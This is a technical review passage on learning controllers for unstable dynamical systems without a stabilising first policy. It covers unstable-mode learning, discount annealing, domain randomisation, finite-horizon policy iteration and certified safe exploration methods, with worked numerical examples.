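The stopping rule relies on a prior, an initial guess about the likely sizes of the entries of A and B. If the prior is too narrow, the ellipsoid can miss the true plant, and the learner then stops with a gain that may not stabilise that plant. The paper suggests setting the width of the prior from a known upper limit on the size of A and B.

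### Learning only the unstable modes

All the algorithms so far estimate the whole of A, which takes about n samples. Hu and colleagues learn only the k unstable modes. The difference is large for n = 128, because at 20% growth per step, 128 steps without control multiply the state by about 14 billion, while 30 steps multiply it by about 240.

Their algorithm, LTS₀, has four stages:

1. It runs the plant without control for t₀ steps, until the unstable modes dominate the state. The next k states then span, to a good approximation, the unstable subspace, which is the set of all combinations of the unstable modes. The columns of a matrix P form a basis of this subspace.
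2. It projects the recorded states onto the subspace and fits a k × k matrix M that maps each projected state to the next one.
3. For each input in turn, it waits for the stable modes to die down again, applies a pulse proportional to the size of the state, and lets the plant run for τ steps. Comparing the result with what M predicts gives one column of a matrix B_τ, the effect of an input on the unstable modes τ steps later.
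4. It applies u = −B_τ⁻¹M^τPᵀx once every τ steps and no input in between.

The learner leaves gaps between inputs because it has a description of the unstable subspace but not of the stable modes. It can therefore only project the state orthogonally onto the unstable subspace, and unless the stable modes are orthogonal to that subspace, the projection includes part of them. Inputs also excite the stable modes directly. Both effects fade while the learner waits.

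Take a plant whose matrix A has rows (1.2, 2) and (0, 0.5), with one input that adds equally to both variables. The unstable mode lies along the first variable and grows by 20% per step. If the learner acts at every step and sets u = −1.2x₁ to cancel the growth it has measured, the closed loop has a spectral radius of about 1.55, which is worse than the 1.2 without control. If it acts only every third step, cancelling the growth over all three steps gives u = −0.36x₁, and the state shrinks by a factor of about 0.64 per three-step cycle in the long run.

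The learner can find this gain in 14 steps. From a start at (1, 1), ten steps without control take the plant to about (23.9, 0.001), which points almost exactly along the unstable mode. One more step takes the first variable to 28.7, so M is 1.2. The learner then applies a pulse of 10, and three steps later the first variable is 97.9. Without the pulse, growth by a factor of M per step would have taken it to 49.5, so the pulse added 48.4, or 4.84 per unit of input. The gain is therefore −1.2³/4.84, or about −0.36. From then on the state falls in a zigzag, because each correction disturbs the stable mode and some of that disturbance feeds back into the first variable.

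About k samples are enough because k states span a k-dimensional subspace, k transitions determine M, and k pulses determine B_τ. The total number of variables, n, affects only the initial wait. A random starting state typically has only about 1/√n of its length along any given direction, so the unstable modes start small in a large plant. Since they outgrow the rest exponentially, the wait grows only as log n. Hu and colleagues prove that the algorithm finishes within about k log n steps and returns a stabilising controller with high probability.

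The theorem has demanding conditions. The plant has no disturbances, no eigenvalue of A has absolute value exactly 1, and one unstable mode grows faster than all the others. The number of inputs equals k in the main version, although an appendix covers other cases. The largest eigenvalue λ₁, the smallest unstable one λₖ and the largest stable one λₖ₊₁ must satisfy

|λ₁|²·|λₖ₊₁| < |λₖ|

With a single unstable mode, this means |λ₁|·|λₖ₊₁| < 1. While the learner waits, its errors grow along with the unstable mode, so waiting helps only if the stable modes decay faster than the unstable mode grows. A plant with modes of 1.2 and 0.5 meets the condition, but one with modes of 1.2 and 0.9 does not, because their product is 1.08. Hu and colleagues believe the condition is not essential. If A is symmetric, the modes are at right angles, and the theorem holds without the condition and with τ = 1.

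In their simulations, with three unstable modes and up to 128 state variables, the number of steps grew almost in proportion to log n. Adding noise to the plant increased the number of steps, but the amount of noise made little difference. These results are somewhat optimistic, because Hu and colleagues discarded runs with numerical problems and repeated them until they had 30 for each setting. They also chose the shortest t₀ and τ that worked by checking the estimates against the true plant. A real learner could not make that check and would need a safety margin. The resulting controller also brings the state down more slowly than one designed from a complete model.

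Zhang, Nakahira and Qu (2024), in *Learning to Stabilize Unknown LTI Systems on a Single Trajectory*, extend the method to noisy plants and to plants with fewer inputs than unstable modes. They take the unstable subspace from the k dominant directions of the whole recorded trajectory, instead of the last k states, which makes the estimate less sensitive to noise. They also let the designer choose any method of stabilising the estimated k-dimensional system, where Hu and colleagues cancel the growth outright. For a plant with m inputs, the state stays below

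exp(O(k log k + log(n − k) + m − log gap))

The gap is small when two unstable modes grow at nearly the same rate. In the worst case, −log gap is of order k², which still does not depend on n. Their condition on the eigenvalues is |λ₁|·|λₖ₊₁| < 1, which is weaker than the original one if there are several unstable modes. The learner does not need to know k exactly, as long as the value it uses is not too small.

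The algorithm measures the effect of the inputs only once the state is large compared with the noise, so the state has to grow first, and it has to grow more on noisier plants. Zhang and colleagues compared four algorithms on one simulated plant with 128 state variables, four unstable modes and three inputs. Their algorithm took the fewest steps, and Hu and colleagues' took the second fewest. Chen and Hazan's algorithm and a classical adaptive controller took far longer because both have to learn the dynamics of the whole plant first. The comparison shows a single run, so it illustrates the theory but gives little evidence of how often the method fails.

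### Plants whose response to the input is known

Engineers often know what an input does even if they do not know how the plant behaves by itself. For example, they may know how strongly an aircraft's elevator pitches the nose without knowing how the airflow will amplify the motion. *On Regularizability and its Application to Online Control of Unstable LTI Systems* (Talebi, Alemzadeh and colleagues, 2020) assumes that B is known and A is not. Its method can then act from the second step. On the 1.2 plant with B = 1, starting at 0.1, the learner first applies no input, and the state rises to 0.12. The learner calculates that A = 1.2 and applies −0.144, which brings the state to zero.

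With more than one state variable, the learner finds out what A does one direction at a time. At every step, it splits the state into a part that lies in directions it has already seen and a part at right angles to them. It cancels the effect of A on the first part, as far as the inputs can, and uses the second part to learn the effect of A in a new direction. With n state variables, it can meet a new direction at most n times.

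If the inputs can push the state in every direction that A produces, and there are no disturbances, the state after t steps is at most Mₜ(A) times its initial size. Talebi and colleagues call Mₜ(A) the instability number. It is the largest possible value of

‖Av₁‖·‖Av₂‖ ⋯ ‖Avₜ‖

over all sets of t unit vectors at right angles to each other. Because the vectors must all differ, they cannot all point in the direction that A stretches most. Suppose A stretches one direction threefold and the squares of its other stretching factors add up to 0.1. The instability number is then between 5 and 6 after three steps and no more than about 2.6 after nine. The usual bound, which assumes the greatest stretch at every step, gives 27 and 19,683.

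The method does not work on every plant that feedback can stabilise. Talebi and colleagues call a plant regularizable if ΠA has a spectral radius below 1, where Π is the projection onto the directions that the inputs cannot push directly. The problem appears in a chain of 20 variables where the input acts only on the last variable and each variable affects only the one before it. Some gain stabilises this chain in the long run, but if the first variable starts at 1 and grows by 20% per step, it reaches about 32 after 19 steps whatever the controller does, because no input can reach it sooner.

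Even a plant that is stable without control can fail the test. If A has rows (0.9, 10) and (0, 0) and the input adds equally to both variables, the spectral radius of ΠA is 4.55, so a controller that always minimises the size of the next state would make this stable plant highly unstable.

Borghesi, Bosso and Notarstefano (2024), in *MR-ARL*, combine a known B with learning the best LQR policy. They work in continuous time, where the plant is dx/dt = Ax + Bu, and they need no stabilising first policy. Their controller has three parts, which run at the same time:

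- An estimator adjusts its estimate of A continuously to fit the measurements, and computes the LQR gain that would be best for the current estimate.
- A reference model simulates how the plant would behave under this gain if the estimate were right. A dither drives the model so that the data stay informative.
- An adaptive controller applies the gain and the dither to the real plant, together with a correction that makes the plant follow the reference model.

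The correction replaces the stabilising first policy. While the estimate of A is wrong, the LQR gain may not stabilise the plant, and the real state drifts away from the reference. The correction changes at a rate that depends on the size of this drift multiplied by the size of the state, so it builds up quickly if the state diverges. In continuous time, the plant dx/dt = ax + u is stable for every gain below −a, so a correction that overshoots does not destabilise it. If a computer updates the input only at intervals, gains that are too strong make the plant unstable again.

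Borghesi and colleagues prove that the state stays bounded, the policy converges to the best one, and the plant ends up following the reference model. These guarantees require a slow enough estimator and a fast enough calculation of the gain. The result is robust to small disturbances, measurement noise and slow changes in the plant. However, it shows only that suitable settings exist, and the designer cannot use it to predict how large the state may become during learning.

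In exchange, the designer has to know a lot about the plant, including B and a convex set of matrices that contains A. The inputs must be able to steer the plant for every matrix in the set. The plant must also meet a matching condition, which means that feedback can cancel the difference between the true A and some known matrix. For example, if a cart's motor changes its velocity, the friction can be unknown because the motor can make up for it. An unknown factor in how velocity changes position would break the condition, because the motor does not act on position directly.

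## The case for finding the first policy away from the running plant

Instability does harm only if it continues, and a simulator or a reset can stop it early. Supporters of this view would therefore find the first gain in simulation, from short runs, or from recorded data, and apply it to the running plant only once it is stabilising.

Even with resets, a learner with a non-stabilising gain has no infinite-horizon gradient to follow. The methods below start from an easier problem in which the first gain has a finite cost, then work back towards the original problem.

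### Discount annealing

Perdomo and colleagues make the problem easier by discounting. If the cost at step t has the weight γᵗ, let z(t) = γ^(t/2)·x(t) and v(t) = γ^(t/2)·u(t). The discounted cost of x and u is then the ordinary cost of z and v, which follow

z(t+1) = √γ·A z(t) + √γ·B v(t)

Discounting by γ is therefore equivalent to multiplying A and B by √γ. The zero gain has a finite cost if √γ·ρ(A) is below 1, which on the 1.2 plant means γ below about 0.69. Discount annealing uses this as follows:

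1. Start with K = 0 and a γ small enough to make its cost finite.
2. Improve K by gradient descent until its discounted cost is close to the lowest possible.
3. Raise γ until the cost of K is between 2.5 and 8 times what it was, finding the new value by trial.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until γ reaches 1, then run gradient descent once more.

Suppose the cost per step is x² + u², and a learner on the 1.2 plant starts at γ = 0.1 and finds the exact optimum in each round.

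| Round | γ | Best gain for this γ | Factor per step on the real plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | −0.124 | 1.076 |
| 2 | 0.7 | −0.670 | 0.530 |
| 3 | 1 | −0.794 | 0.406 |

The first gain does not stabilise the plant, but it has a finite cost at γ = 0.7, so gradient descent can continue from it. The second gain is stabilising, and raising γ from 0.7 to 1 increases its cost by only 12%, so the learner can move directly to the undiscounted problem.

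Discounting also keeps the gradients and the runs manageable. At K = 0 and γ = 0.1, the gradient is 0.33, compared with 1.13 million for the undiscounted 26-step rollout. The first five steps account for all but 0.006% of the discounted cost. At the start of the second round, the learner needs 22 steps to capture 99% of the cost, and the state grows fivefold in that time.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that the method returns a stabilising, nearly optimal gain for any linear plant that some gain can stabilise, which settled a question Fazel and colleagues had left open. The method needs at most 64·tr(P*)⁴·ln(1/γ₀) rounds, where γ₀ is the first discount factor and tr(P*) is the sum of the diagonal entries of the optimal cost matrix. For the 1.2 plant this bound is about 2,140 rounds, which is very loose. The theorem also limits the temporary growth under the final gain to a factor of √(2·tr(P*)),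 or about 2 for the same plant.

### Why one discounted problem is not enough

Perdomo and colleagues prove that solving a single discounted problem, though simpler, can produce a gain that fails to stabilize the plant. Their example uses a plant with A = diag(0, 2). For any cost weights and any discount factor γ below ¼, there is a matrix B for which the inputs can steer the whole plant but the best discounted gain leaves it unstable.

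The second variable shows how this happens. Suppose the input has only a weak effect on it:

x(t+1) = 2x(t) + 0.1u(t)

With a discount factor of γ = 0.2 and a start at x = 1, applying no input gives a cost of 5. The gain with the lowest cost, −0.19, gives 4.82 and still lets the state grow by a factor of 1.98 per step. A stabilising gain must lie between −30 and −10, and every gain in that range gives a cost above 126. Stabilising the state takes strong inputs, which add to the cost immediately, and the discount gives little weight to the later growth they would prevent.

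Annealing overcomes this problem by increasing the weight on later growth in stages. If γ rises as far as the rule allows each time, the learner finds its first stabilising gain in the sixth round, when γ is about 0.53.

### The cart-pole simulation

Perdomo and colleagues tested the method on a nonlinear cart-pole sampled 20 times a second, drawing starting states from a sphere around the upright position. In 20 trials with radii of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, the learner always found a stabilising gain within 9 rounds. At a radius of about 0.75, the state diverged in some trials even with γ below 1. Divergence in a simulator damages no equipment, but here it left the gradient undefined, so the learner could not improve.

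They then measured the largest ball of starting states from which each final gain brings the pole back upright. For comparison, they designed two controllers from the exact linear model. The LQR gain achieved a radius of 0.703, and an H-infinity controller, which minimises the effect of the worst possible disturbance, achieved 0.506.

| Starting radius in training | Radius of attraction, range over five trials |
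|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.702–0.704 |
| 0.3 | 0.711–0.713 |
| 0.5 | 0.727–0.734 |
| 0.6 | 0.731–0.744 |
| 0.7 | 0.769–0.777 |

With small starting radii, the learner's gain ends up close to the LQR gain because the pole stays where the linear model is accurate. With larger radii, the learner encounters the nonlinear dynamics and its gain adapts to them. At a radius of 0.7, the learner's cost was also lower, at 15.2 to 15.4 compared with 16.5 to 16.8 for LQR.

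Nine rounds amount to about 14 years of simulated cart-pole time, because each round used 200 gradients and each gradient used 5,000 runs of 1,000 steps. Perdomo and colleagues did not tune these settings, and they found that 40 gradients per round and 400 steps per run were enough at a radius of 0.1.

A physical cart-pole could not replace the simulator even with unlimited time. On a linear plant, the learner can record an ordinary run and apply the discount afterwards. On a nonlinear plant, discounting the cost and damping the dynamics are no longer equivalent, and the proof needs the damped version:

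x(t+1) = √γ·G(x(t), Kx(t))

Here G is the function that gives the plant's next state. With γ = 0.5, a simulator can calculate that a pole at 10 degrees will next be at 12 and place it at 8.5 instead, but a real pole will go to 12. Perdomo and colleagues leave open whether a proof is possible without damping. Their guarantee for nonlinear plants covers only a small neighbourhood of the operating point, although the method worked over a much larger region in their experiments.

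### Many models instead of one

A gain that works in one simulator may fail on a plant with slightly different parameters. Domain randomisation, a common technique in robotics, trains a policy on many simulated plants with randomly chosen parameters. *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) combines it with discount annealing. The method minimises the average LQR cost over a sample of linear models, starting from K = 0 and a discount factor γ small enough to keep the discounted cost finite on every model.

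At γ = 1 the average is finite only if the gain stabilises every model in the sample. Averaging also weakens the theory, because gradient domination does not carry over from one model to several. The gradients of different models can cancel at a gain that is not the best one, so the proof requires the models to be nearly identical. For models close to the 1.2 plant, the theorem holds only if A and B vary by no more than about 0.00000005.

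The method works far outside that range. Fujinami and colleagues tried it on a linearised pendulum whose mass and length each varied between 0.75 and 1.25, which makes the input's effect vary by up to a factor of 4.6. With samples of 10, 20 and 500 models, the learner found a gain that stabilised every model in the sample. They found no case in which large differences between models stopped the learner, except where no single gain could stabilise them all.

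### Incomplete measurements

The methods so far assume that the sensors measure every state variable. *Model-Free Output Feedback Stabilization via Policy Gradient Methods* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2026) extends annealing to a controller that receives only y = Cx and applies u = Ky. A gain K that stabilises the system may not exist. If a cart moves without friction and the sensor reads only its position, no gain on that reading stabilises it, because the controller also needs the velocity. The theory therefore assumes that a stabilising K exists.

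Even then, the stabilising gains can form several separate regions, and gradient descent can stall at a gain that is not the best. Zhang and colleagues settle for less. Their learner stops each round when the estimated gradient is small, then raises γ by an amount that keeps the cost finite. If every weight in Q is at least q and the current discounted cost is J, then γ can rise by any factor below

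J/(J − q)

The cost-to-go xᵀPx falls by at least the fraction q/J at every step of the damped plant, so the damping can be reduced by a corresponding amount. In the first round on the 1.2 plant, J is 1.148 and q is 1, so γ can rise from 0.1 to 0.77. The true limit for that round's gain is 0.86.

The learner estimates the gradient from runs with slightly altered gains, as Fazel and colleagues' learner does. The designer must supply upper limits on the spectral radius of A and on the sizes of B and C. The proof also assumes that gains with small gradients cannot have arbitrarily high costs. Zhang and colleagues verify this assumption for a special class of plants with one input and one unstable mode. Their linearised cart-pole is outside that class, but the learner stabilised it, with γ reaching 1 within 150 rounds.

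They also compare how many runs the methods need. With full measurements, the number grows as n²m for a plant with n state variables and m inputs. Learning only the k unstable modes reduces this to roughly k²m. With n = 100 and k = 2, that is 2,500 times fewer runs, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

### Noise that grows with the state

When disturbances are proportional to the state or the input, a plant can be unstable even if its average motion decays. Suppose a state decays at a rate of 0.1 per second and random disturbances of strength 0.5 multiply it. Its mean square then grows at a rate of 2 × (−0.1) + 0.5² = 0.05 per second.

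In *Stabilizer Design for Policy Iteration in Stochastic Linear Quadratic Control*, Cao, Wang and Cao (2026) treat such plants in continuous time. They subtract a constant from the diagonal of A instead of multiplying A and B by √γ. The subtraction lowers the growth rate of the mean square by a known amount, the shift, without changing the noise. The learner starts with a shift large enough for the zero gain to stabilise the shifted plant. In each round, it takes one step of policy iteration, then reduces the shift by less than the decay rate that the new gain guarantees. Once the shift falls below zero, the gain stabilises the real plant.

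The method was tested on a simulated power system with three state variables: valve position, turbine power and generator frequency. Without control, the mean square of the state grew at a rate of 3.49 per second. After 25 rounds, the learner had a gain that made the mean square shrink at a rate of 2.34 per second. The proof assumes exact averages over the noise, which no finite amount of data can provide, so the practical version relies on numerical checks.

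### Why a finite horizon makes any policy assessable

Annealing and spectrum assignment both require each intermediate gain to stabilise the damped or shifted plant. *Data-Driven Policy Iteration Without an Initial Stabilizing Policy* removes that requirement by summing costs over a finite interval. A linear plant's state can grow only by a finite factor in that time under a bounded policy, so the policy's cost is finite. The learner can then compare and improve policies before it finds a stabilising one.

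The method works in continuous time, but three steps of the 1.2 plant show the idea. The gain may differ from step to step. Working backwards from P(3) = 0, the cost of continuing from x = 1 at step t is

P(t) = 1 + K(t)² + (1.2 + K(t))²·P(t+1)

If K = +0.3 at every step, then P(2) = 1.09, P(1) = 3.54 and P(0) = 9.06. Policy improvement sets

K(t) = −1.2·P(t+1)/(1 + P(t+1))

which gives −0.94, −0.63 and 0 for the three steps. The last gain is zero because nothing after that step counts. The first gain, −0.94, stabilises the plant if the controller keeps using it, and the next round changes it to −0.76. With an infinite horizon, policy iteration from the same start never reached a stabilising gain.

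A horizon that is too short, like heavy discounting, can produce a gain that doesn't stabilise the plant. On the plant with the weak input, the best first gain is −0.2 for two steps, −3.3 for four and −8.1 for five. It stabilises the plant only at six steps, where it reaches −12.4. The method therefore lengthens the horizon until the first gain passes a Lyapunov test, which is also computed from data. It then starts ordinary policy iteration from that gain.

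The method adds a safety margin by evaluating policies on a modified plant whose state grows faster than the real one's by a chosen rate ρ. With a long enough horizon, the resulting gain makes the real state decay at a rate of at least ρ. The learner never has to run the modified plant, because it can account for ρ in its calculations with data from the real one.

Value iteration, an older alternative, also needs no stabilising policy because it starts from a cost matrix instead of a gain. In continuous time, however, it usually relies on small or shrinking steps and can converge slowly.

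### Searching only the unstable modes

Large simulations add another problem, because a policy that takes a thousand state variables as input has many parameters to learn. Werner and Peherstorfer instead train a policy that takes only the unstable part of the state as input. For a nonlinear plant, the states that leave the operating point along its unstable modes form a curved surface, the unstable manifold. A few linear coordinates describe this surface near the operating point.

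The choice of coordinates matters. Principal component analysis, the usual way to compress data, picks the directions in which the state varies most. One of their examples has modes of 0.9 and 1.1:

x₁(t+1) = 0.9x₁(t) + u(t)

x₂(t+1) = 0.1x₁(t) + 1.1x₂(t)

As the unstable mode grows, the data line up with the x₂ axis. But feedback on x₂ alone cannot stabilise this plant, because the two closed-loop eigenvalues always add up to 2, so at least one has magnitude 1 or more. The controller should instead feed back z = 0.5x₁ + x₂, which follows z(t+1) = 1.1z(t) + 0.5u(t) regardless of the stable mode. With u = −z, the closed-loop eigenvalues are 0.6 and 0.9.

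This coordinate comes from a left eigenvector of A, which is an eigenvector of A's transpose. Running the plant reveals how A acts on a state, but not how its transpose does. A simulator that supports automatic differentiation can calculate both, so Werner and Peherstorfer obtain the coordinates without forming the full matrix.

| Simulated plant | State variables | Inputs | Unstable modes |
|---|---|---|---|
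| Reaction and diffusion | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Tubular chemical reactor | 998 | 2 | 2 |
| Crystal clusters | 1,000 | 3 | 2 |

Once it has the coordinates, the learner can build a small linear model from one query of the full simulation per unstable mode plus one per input. The total is two queries for the first plant, four for the second and five for the third. The learner then trains a neural-network policy on the small model and refines it on the full simulation. Werner and Peherstorfer prove that a policy that stabilises the small model also stabilises the full one near the operating point. In their experiments, the approach worked with few samples on plants where training on the full state failed.

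### Where the data come from

The methods differ in what they demand from the designer and from the plant.

| Method | Plant | Source of data | What the designer must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount annealing | Linear, or smooth and near the operating point | Simulated runs from many starting states | A small enough first γ, and damped dynamics if the plant is nonlinear |
| Annealing over random models | Linear | The matrices of the sampled models | A range of models that one gain can stabilise |
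| Annealing with output feedback | Linear | Runs with altered gains | Limits on ρ(A) and on the sizes of B and C |
| Spectrum assignment | Linear, with noise proportional to state and input | Short runs from chosen states | Enough varied data |
| Finite-horizon bootstrap | Linear, without noise | Recorded runs as long as the horizon | A decay rate, and enough varied data |
| Latent-manifold search | Smooth and near the operating point | A differentiable simulator | The operating point |

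Spectrum assignment and the finite-horizon bootstrap can reuse recorded data, so a bad intermediate gain never acts on the plant, but someone still has to record that data safely. Cao and colleagues did so in simulation with 800 reset experiments. Each experiment set a starting state and a constant input, then averaged 10,000 runs. Each run lasted 0.04 seconds, in which the mean square would grow by about 15% at its uncontrolled rate, so the instability was harmless. Doing the same on a real power system would have required eight million resets to chosen states.

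The bootstrap method needs records as long as its horizon, which is a problem because plants that are hard to control tend to need longer horizons. The weak-input plant needs six steps, and without control its state grows 64-fold in that time. A controller could keep the state bounded during recording, but it would already be a stabilising first policy. The method is then useful mainly when the learner cannot start from that controller, for example because the controller is a human operator.

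### From the simulator to the plant

A first gain found in a simulator must also stabilise the real plant, despite the differences between the two. For the 1.2 plant, annealing ends at a gain of −0.794, which still works if the real input has only about a quarter of its simulated effect. The weak-input plant has a smaller margin. Its final gain is −15, and the closed loop becomes unstable if the real input is a third weaker than the simulated one. Stopping at the first stabilising gain would leave even less margin, so there is good reason to continue until γ = 1. Perdomo and colleagues note that a cost function designed for robustness might give better margins than LQR but would be harder to analyse.

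Training on random models addresses the problem directly. Fujinami and colleagues tested it on a small laboratory pendulum that a motor balances by swinging a horizontal arm. They had only rough estimates of several of the pendulum's physical parameters. The gain trained on random models kept the pendulum upright and near the centre more often than an LQR gain computed as if the estimates were exact.

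A wider range of models covers larger modelling errors, but there may be no single gain that stabilises every model in the range. The designer then has to narrow the range by measuring the real plant, which means running it before a stabilising policy is available.

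## The case for certifying each exploratory step before it is taken

Supporters of certified exploration let the learner take its measurements on the real plant. They accept a poor first policy as long as it is safe somewhere, such as close to the operating point. The learner starts there and tries a new input only if the data so far show that the plant can recover afterwards. Each measurement improves the model, which lets the learner certify more states and inputs.

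A one-variable plant shows how the certified region can grow:

x(t+1) = g(x(t)) + u(t)

The learner knows only that the function g changes by at most twice as much as x does. Its first policy works for states between −0.1 and 0.1, and it measures g exactly at both ends of this range. At a state x above 0.1, g(x) differs from g(0.1) by at most 2(x − 0.1). If the input cancels g(0.1), the size of the next state is at most 2(x − 0.1), which is less than x when x is below 0.2. The same holds on the negative side, so the learner has certified a region twice as wide without entering the new part. It can now move to just below 0.2, measure g there and double the region again. Seven rounds extend the limit from 0.1 to almost 12.8.

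The number 2 is a Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how fast a function can change. A learner that assumed 5 would widen the region by only a quarter per round and need 22 rounds to reach 12.8. Assuming too small a constant is worse because the state can leave the certified region. If g can actually change by 4 per unit, the state can jump from a certified 0.19 to an uncertified 0.36.

### Growing a region of attraction

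Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, extended this idea to plants with several variables, noisy measurements and an unknown response to the input. They split the dynamics into a known approximate model and an unknown error. Their method needs four things:

- a first policy with a region of attraction, which may be small;
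- Lipschitz constants for the dynamics and for the policies, which can be neural networks;
- a Lyapunov function v;
- a statistical model with error bounds that hold for all states and inputs at once with a chosen probability, 1 − δ.

The statistical model is a Gaussian process, which predicts a function's value at any point from measurements at other points and gives a standard deviation for each prediction. The standard deviation is small near the data and grows with distance. The designer chooses a function called the kernel, which determines how quickly it grows. The error bound is the standard deviation multiplied by a factor β.

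Each round has four steps:

1. The learner improves the policy using the current model.
2. It finds the largest value c for which the new policy passes a test at every grid point with v(x) ≤ c. These states form the certified region.
3. Among the state–input pairs in this region, it keeps those whose worst-case next state is also in the region, and picks the one with the most uncertain outcome.
4. It drives the plant to that state, applies the input, records the result and lets the current policy bring the plant back.

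The test in step 2 is

v(worst-case next state) < v(x) − Lτ

where τ is the largest distance from any state to the nearest grid point. The margin Lτ covers the states between grid points. The constant L is L_v·L_f·(L_π + 1) + L_v, where L_v, L_f and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of the Lyapunov function, the dynamics and the policy. For the 1.2 plant with u = −0.5x and, for simplicity, v = |x|, L is 2.8. With τ = 0.01, the margin is 0.028. Since v falls by 0.3|x| per step, the test fails for states within about 0.09 of zero, even with a perfect model. The first policy has to cover this gap, and the method takes its safety there as given.

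Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every certified region lies inside the true region of attraction and no experiment takes the plant outside that true region. After finitely many measurements, the learner has also explored at least as much as an ideal learner that knows, to within a chosen accuracy, how v changes at every state–input pair it has certified. The proof assumes that the learner can reach any state in the certified region and that the designer knows a bound on how strongly the unknown error varies.

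The method was tested on a simulated inverted pendulum whose motor was too weak to recover from large angles. The first policy was based on a linear model that underestimated the mass and ignored friction, so it pushed too weakly and worked only in a small region. After 50 measurements, a neural-network policy performed far better and had a much larger certified region, which lay inside the true safe region. The pendulum never fell during learning.

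The guarantee is probabilistic, but δ covers the whole learning process, and a smaller δ costs little. In the theorem,

β = B + 4σ√(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))

where B is the bound on the unknown error, σ describes the measurement noise, and γ measures how much the data could have revealed. With γ = 10, lowering δ from 5% to one in a million increases the second term by only a third. The weaker point is that δ does not cover the risk that B or a Lipschitz constant is wrong.

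In the pendulum experiment, Berkenkamp and colleagues found the theoretical β too cautious and fixed it at 2. The bounds then hold with high probability at any single state, but not at every state simultaneously. Two standard deviations cover about 95% of a normal distribution, so about 50 of 1,000 grid points could be expected to fall outside their bounds. The practical version also loses the guarantee on how far the learner explores.

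### How model accuracy limits the certified region

Yang and colleagues asked how large the certified region can become. For each state and input, their model lists every next state that is still possible. The feasible zone is the set of state–input pairs from which the learner can respect the constraints forever, whichever listed states follow. Their method alternates between computing the largest feasible zone for the current model and using data from that zone to remove next states from the lists. It stops when neither the zone nor the model can improve, a point they call the equilibrium of safe exploration.

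They also prove that the zone can grow only if data from inside it can be used to infer how the plant behaves outside it. This requires some assumption about continuity, usually a Lipschitz constant.

The result can depend sharply on the Lipschitz constant. One test plant is an object that moves without friction, with whole-number positions, velocities and inputs. Its true Lipschitz constant is about 1.73. At the start, the learner has an exact model of the dynamics only near the origin.

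| Assumed Lipschitz constant | Radius of exact knowledge at the start | Share of the true feasible zone found |
|---|---|---|
| 1.73 | 2 | 100% |
| 1.90 | 2 | 100% |
| 2.00 | 2 | 1.08% |
| 2.50 | 2 | 0.84% |
| 1.73 | 1 | 0.44% |
| 1.73 | 0 | 0.04% |

The one-variable plant behaves similarly if the learner considers only states 0.05 apart. After measuring g at 0.1, the learner tries to certify 0.15. With an assumed constant of 2.9, the worst-case next state is 0.145, which is smaller than 0.15, so exploration continues and eventually covers every state. With a constant of 3, the worst case is 0.15, so the state might not shrink and the learner never takes its first exploratory step, although the plant is just as safe.

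Overestimating the constant is therefore safe but can make exploration useless. Yang and colleagues suggest starting with a high estimate and lowering it until the zone grows, without going below the true value. They also describe a statistical method for estimating the constant from the steepest slopes in recorded data.

The learner found the whole feasible zone for the frictionless object, but only about 52% of it for a pendulum, and only 10% when the pendulum's initial model was slightly less certain. For a three-variable vehicle that had to steer around an obstacle, it found about 96%. It violated no constraints on any of the plants. Its model of the frictionless object still listed several wrong next states for each pair outside the zone, so a complete certificate does not require a model that is accurate everywhere.

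### Handing control to a backup policy

A learner doesn't need to map the safe region if it already has a cautious policy to fall back on. SOOPER, an algorithm from *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026), takes this policy from an inexact simulator or from recorded data. The policy may perform poorly, but it must be safe on every model that is plausible at the start.

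Safety here means a limit on accumulated cost. Each step has a safety cost, such as 1 for touching an obstacle, and the expected discounted total for an episode must stay within a budget d. Before each action u in state x, the learner checks whether

cost so far + γᵗ·Q(x, u) < d

where γ is the discount factor and Q is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of applying u now and following the backup policy afterwards. Finding the worst plausible model at every step would take too much computation. SOOPER instead predicts the cost with its best model and adds a penalty wherever that model is uncertain, which gives an upper bound on the worst case.

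If the check fails, the backup policy takes over. Suppose the budget is 10 and the episode has cost 4 so far. The learner may take an action with an estimated discounted future cost of 5, but not one with 7. The backup policy can still be expected to stay within the budget, because the previous action passed the same check.

Between episodes, the learner trains its own policy in simulation, using the learned model. A simulated run ends wherever the backup policy would have taken over, and the learner is credited with only a low estimate of what the backup policy would have earned from there. Training therefore favors safe routes that earn more than this estimate, and in the experiments the backup policy took over less and less often. A bonus for visiting uncertain states encourages exploration.

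SOOPER updates its model with data from every step, whichever policy was acting. This avoids a problem in the queueing experiment of Pavse and colleagues, where PPO learned only from the short periods when its own policy was in control.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, SOOPER keeps the expected cost within the budget in every episode and its average regret per episode tends to zero. They then tested it on five simulated tasks, each with a backup policy trained on slightly wrong dynamics. It stayed within the budget on all five, and also when random disturbances of up to a quarter of the maximum input distorted its actions.

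SOOPER also trained a remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres, with 60 control steps a second. Averaged over five repetitions, it roughly doubled the reward of the initial policy, which had been trained in a simulator, and kept to the safety budget throughout. In a second experiment, the backup policy came from about ten minutes of recorded driving, and SOOPER again improved on it within the budget.

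A limit on expected cost is a weak form of safety for some machines. If a crash has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.1, a policy that crashes in one episode out of ten satisfies the limit, ignoring discounting. Wendl and colleagues name guarantees for individual states, and learning in a single run without resets, as open problems.

### Checking the policy on sampled models

Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) write in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* that adding penalties for uncertainty can make a learner more cautious than necessary. Their learner samples complete models from a Gaussian process and accepts a policy only if its expected cost stays within a slightly reduced budget on every one. After each episode, it adjusts the models to fit the new error bounds.

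The proof relies on at least one sampled model being close to the real plant. A policy that is safe on all the samples is then safe on that model, and the reduction in the budget covers the difference between that model and the plant.

The policy must also explore, which means the total uncertainty across the states it is expected to visit must be high enough. Among the safe policies that meet this condition, the learner chooses the one that earns the most reward. When no safe policy meets it, there is little left to learn and exploration stops.

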